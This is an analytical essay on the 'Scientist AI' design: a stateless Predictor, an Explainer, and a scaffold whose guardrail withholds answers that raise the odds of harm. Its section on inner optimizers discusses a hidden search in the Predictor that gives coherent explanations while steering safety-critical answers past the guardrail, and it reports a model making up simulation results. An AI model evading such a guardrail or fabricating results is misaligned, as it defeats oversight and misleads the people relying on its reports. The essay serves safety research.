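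This experiment would have to change for samplers, because training on simulated cases for the same length of time produces the same proposal network with or without a sampler. Researchers could instead train one network until its own answers were accurate enough, and another only until its answers reached the same accuracy after the sampler corrected them. Testing both for internal search would show whether using a sampler lets developers stop training before that search develops.

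## The Scientist AI design: a predictor and a network that proposes explanations

Scientist AI is a design for a system that answers questions with calibrated probabilities and has no goals of its own. Trained networks do most of the inference, but the system can also compute an answer by calling them repeatedly in an explicit loop. The loop resembles a sampler with a learned proposal, except that it has no outside target density. The same network supplies the probabilities and scores the proposals.

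### A world model and an inference machine

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) splits the system into two parts. One part, the world model, generates theories that each describe a piece of a causal model. It should generate each theory in proportion to the theory's prior probability times the probability the theory gives to the data. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory that is ten bits longer than another must make the data about 1,000 times as probable to be generated equally often.

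The inference machine answers questions, and the correct answer is an average over all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 90% and predicts a 1% chance that an action will cause harm, while another has a posterior probability of 10% and predicts a 90% chance. The average is about 10%. A system that kept only the leading theory would report 1%, and Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this kind of overconfidence.

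Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because a description of how the world works is often much shorter than the computation needed to answer questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. The world model can also simulate as many training examples for the inference machine as the available compute allows. Researchers have so far used these methods only for short theories in particular domains, and Bengio and colleagues say that scaling them up has yet to be demonstrated.

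### The case against MCMC

Bengio and colleagues prefer amortized inference to MCMC because MCMC chains move slowly between modes and must be run again for every query, while a trained network may generalize to cases that were not in its training data.

The objection about modes is correct for chains that make small moves, but training has the same difficulty. The world model has to learn from a formula for the posterior, without examples of correct theories, and the lattice flows lost modes under similar conditions. Bengio and colleagues propose training it with GFlowNets, in which a network builds objects piece by piece and learns to produce each with probability proportional to a given score. The training candidates can come from any source, so developers can choose more of them from regions where the network does badly. Even so, Bengio and colleagues compare the task to finding every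 mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and accept that nothing guarantees success. They suggest giving the system all the theories that scientists have already proposed, which protects against overlooking a known theory but not an unknown one.

The argument about run-time computation is stronger, especially if the system has to check every action that other AI systems propose. Generalization is also an advantage, but a network produces an answer in unfamiliar cases whether or not it has generalized correctly. A sampler that used the trained network for its proposals would still evaluate the target density in each new case.

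Bengio and colleagues emphasise that their training objective has a single best solution, the correct conditional probability, so larger networks and longer training should bring the answers closer to it. They also allow extra computation at run time, because a user with one difficult question can't wait for a larger network. They model this on AlphaGo's tree search and the written reasoning of language models. The system would generate short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of a particular answer. Bengio and colleagues do not propose an acceptance test for these explanations.

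### The Predictor, the Explainer and the scaffold

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version of the design, developed mainly at Bengio's organisation LawZero. Its central network, the Predictor Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y|x), an estimate of the probability that y is true. Q is stateless, so its answer depends only on the current query.

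The training data distinguish facts from claims. If a Flat Earth website says that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record only that the website said so. The claim itself is a latent statement, meaning the data do not directly show whether it is true, so Q has to estimate its probability. This is meant to train Q to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

Q can answer immediately or with help from a second network, the Explainer:

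1. The Explainer reads the query and proposes a few relevant latent statements, sometimes arranged in a chain or graph.
2. Q estimates the probability of each statement, and the program draws it as true or false with that probability.
3. Q estimates the probability of y given x and the drawn truth values.
4. The program repeats this and averages the estimates from step 3.

For example, Q's estimate for a mathematical conjecture may be uncertain even though Q can assess each step of a proof sketch. The proposed statements also give the user an explanation to inspect. In sampling terms, each run is a particle, but all particles have equal weight.

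Everything that involves pursuing a goal belongs in the scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls Q and other tools. The scaffold can search databases, choose which answers to release and even run an agent, but it has to select among options by explicit criteria that people can audit. One criterion is a guardrail against a specified harm. The scaffold uses Q to compute the probability of the harm with the answer released and with it withheld, then withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of the harm by at least a set threshold. For example, if the probability is 0.1% when the answer is withheld and 0.2% when it is released, the log odds rise by 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

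Q may predict the consequences of its own answers, but training must never reward or select it for those consequences. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor disinterested.

### The reply on inner optimizers

Statelessness limits what Q can retain between calls, but Q could still search within a call. The 2025 paper argued that hidden goals would be penalized in two ways. Ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would divide a theory's prior probability by 1,024, and any computation used for a secret plan would be unavailable for prediction. The first penalty applies to theories that the world model writes out, not to the weights of the inference network. The second discourages planning that doesn't help prediction, but not an internal search that makes predictions more accurate.

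The 2026 reply doesn't depend on whether Q contains a search. Bengio and colleagues argue that a harm that is difficult to bring about would require many coordinated errors, whatever caused them. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log odds of the harm above a chosen limit. They then group possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that

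probability of training a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Training can multiply that share within a band by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is harder. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. The paper's example of how small R might be is a chatbot that would have to get past the guardrail 100 times with each of 100 users. If each of those 10,000 errors occurred independently in 1% of Predictors, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all of them.

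Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But an inner optimizer is a reason to expect the errors to be dependent, because a single mechanism could produce all 10,000. If one Predictor in a million in some band contained such a mechanism, R would be at least one in a million. Nobody can estimate R by drawing random networks and counting, because random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's. Bengio and colleagues accept that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. They also accept that experiments could show that R is large but could not alone certify that it is small.

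The paper also argues that a dangerous optimizer would have to be visible in the Explainer's statements or depart from the correct posterior, which training penalises. But the penalty may be tiny. If each of the 10,000 errors adds 5 nats to the loss on its own query, and training averages the loss over a billion equally weighted queries, the average rises by only 0.00005 nats. Training therefore has to give the guardrail's queries extra weight, which helps only if that weight reaches the queries where Q fails.

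Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a network to report what it internally represents. Q might hold information that it can't express as statements, and an optimizer in its weights might produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Small permitted risks can also accumulate. If 100 released answers each raise the log odds of harm by 0.05, each stays below a threshold of 0.1, but together they could multiply the odds by e^5, about 150. The paper leaves it to developers to show that a whole series of releases is safe.

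### When the Explainer can change the answer

The averaging step is harmless if Q is coherent, meaning that all its answers fit a single probability distribution. A latent statement z is either true or false, so the laws of probability require

Q(y|x) = Q(y|x, z true) × Q(z true|x) + Q(y|x, z false) × Q(z false|x)

The left-hand side doesn't contain z, so every latent statement gives the same average, and the Explainer cannot bias the answer by choosing one over another. This holds even if the Explainer uses the truth values already drawn to choose its next statement, as long as the program keeps every run. With many statements, there are too many combinations of truth values to list, so the program has to sample them. The Explainer's choices then affect how much the estimate varies between runs, but not its long-run average.

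Bengio and colleagues write that in practice Q will never be exactly consistent. Suppose that y is "the patient has pneumonia" and Q gives these invented probabilities for two latent statements:

| Latent statement | Probability it is true | Pneumonia if true | Pneumonia if false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chest X-ray would show a shadow | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The white cell count is high | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

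Each row looks reasonable, but no single distribution fits both. An Explainer that always proposes the X-ray gives an answer of 50%, one that always proposes the blood count gives 70%, and one that proposes each half the time gives 60%. Running the loop longer only makes the resulting figure more precise.

A modest inconsistency can become a large one if training rewards the Explainer for finding particular kinds of statement. Suppose 1,000 possible latent statements give averages scattered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A statement chosen at random will usually give an average between 0.4 and 0.6, but the highest of the 1,000 will be about 0.66. The 2025 proposal to look for explanations that reduce uncertainty could have this effect, because an average further from 0.5 looks more certain. If Q were coherent, every latent statement would give the same average, so the choice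 of statement would not change the result.

In the fever example, the program calculated the target density from a formula, so a network that proposed pneumonia too often could not change it. Here, Q estimates the probability of the blood count, the probability of pneumonia given the blood count, and any direct answer that the program might use as a check. If these estimates are inconsistent with each other, importance weights can't fix them, because Q doesn't define a single distribution for the weights to correct towards.

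### How coherent current language models are

No one has published a trained Q to test, but language models give some idea of how large the problem could be. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three of them for the probabilities of future political, economic, technological and social events. They checked whether the answers obeyed three rules:

- Descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
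- The probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes should add up to 1.
- A narrower event should not be more probable than a wider one that includes it. A film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than one of at least 90%.

Breaking any of these rules allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. Someone who used those probabilities as prices for bets that each pay 1 if their outcome occurs would spend 1.10 and get back exactly 1.

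When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, more than half the answers broke the rule for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions in the same chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no common set of beliefs across conversations.

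A stateless Q resembles the separate chats, because each call starts without the earlier answers. A single Explainer run is more like the single chat, because Q is given the truth values drawn so far. We might therefore expect answers to be fairly consistent within a run, and less so between runs that use different statements. The 50% and 70% came from runs of the second kind.

The scaffold could include Q's earlier answers in the context of each new query. Q would still be stateless, and the answers would be in a readable log. But if an early answer were wrong, Q might make later answers consistent with the mistake, and the results could depend on the order of the questions.

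The test has only ten scenarios per rule, so one violation in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. The rates measure how often a model broke a rule, not by how much, so they can't show whether a 20-point difference is typical. These models were not trained to approximate a posterior, whereas Q's training would penalise inconsistency. The results apply more directly to the 2025 paper's short-term plan, which adapts existing language models as guardrails, than to a Q trained from scratch.

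Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their beliefs correctly as evidence arrives. They generated artificial worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models all the relevant probabilities, so that a Bayesian program could calculate the exact posterior for comparison. Without written reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points lower than the program's. With reasoning, their posteriors were nearly exact, and Gemma-4-31B matched the program's performance.

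In a harder version, the posterior had no closed form and had to be estimated by simulation. Gemini-2.5-Pro set up the problem correctly but could not run a simulation, and it sometimes made up the results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working Monte Carlo estimator and came close to the reference posterior, which the researchers had also estimated by simulation. The improvement came from moving the repeated steps out of the network and into code.

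### What further checks would add

An exact acceptance test requires a target density. The program could build one from Q by fixing a list of latent statements and their order, then multiplying Q's probability for each statement given the ones before it. This always produces a coherent distribution, but the program can sample from it directly by drawing the statements in turn, so it wouldn't need an acceptance test. Fixing the list would also make the programmer, instead of the Explainer, choose between 50% and 70%, and the system would lose the Explainer's ability to find statements suited to each query.

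An acceptance test would be more useful for theories whose probability can be calculated without Q. If a theory is a program that assigns a probability to the data, its length determines the prior and running it gives the likelihood. A sampler could use a network's theories as proposals and correct for how often the network proposes each one. Each step would take a lot of computation, because it would require running a whole theory on the data.

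Most theories about the world leave many variables unstated, so calculating a theory's likelihood is itself a hard inference problem. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the inference machine could estimate these likelihoods. They expected it to underrate theories that take a lot of computation to reason with, and they compared this to using chemistry when the equations of quantum physics take too long to solve. An acceptance test that used these estimates would keep this bias in its output.

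A coherence check doesn't need a target density. The program calculates the same probability several times, each time through a different latent statement, and compares the results. Each statement needs three calls to Q, so ten statements need 30. If the answers range from 50% to 70%, the program can report the range or withhold the answer, but the check doesn't show which figure is right. The program also can't check everything, since 1,000 statements form about half a million pairs. Developers could train Q to remove the inconsistencies they find, but they would need to hold some checks out of training to see whether Q had become more coherent in general.

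Q could pass the check and still be inaccurate. For example, its outputs could be perfectly consistent but imply that a dangerous action is safe. Developers would need outside evidence, such as measurements or the results of running code, to detect such an error.

Using several Explainers would reduce the influence of any one network's preferences. If four Explainers chose their statements independently, averaging their answers would halve the standard deviation caused by those choices. But Explainers trained on the same data with the same objective would probably share many preferences. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, averaging four would reduce the standard deviation by only about 20%, and adding more could not reduce it by more than about 30% in total.

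For a guardrail, the program could use the highest of the four harm estimates instead of the average, so that an Explainer that favoured reassuring statements could not get an action approved on its own. This would cause more false alarms. If each Explainer wrongly blocked 2% of safe actions, independently of the others, the four together would block about 8%. Training and running four Explainers also takes roughly four times the computation of one, and all four would still rely on the same Q.
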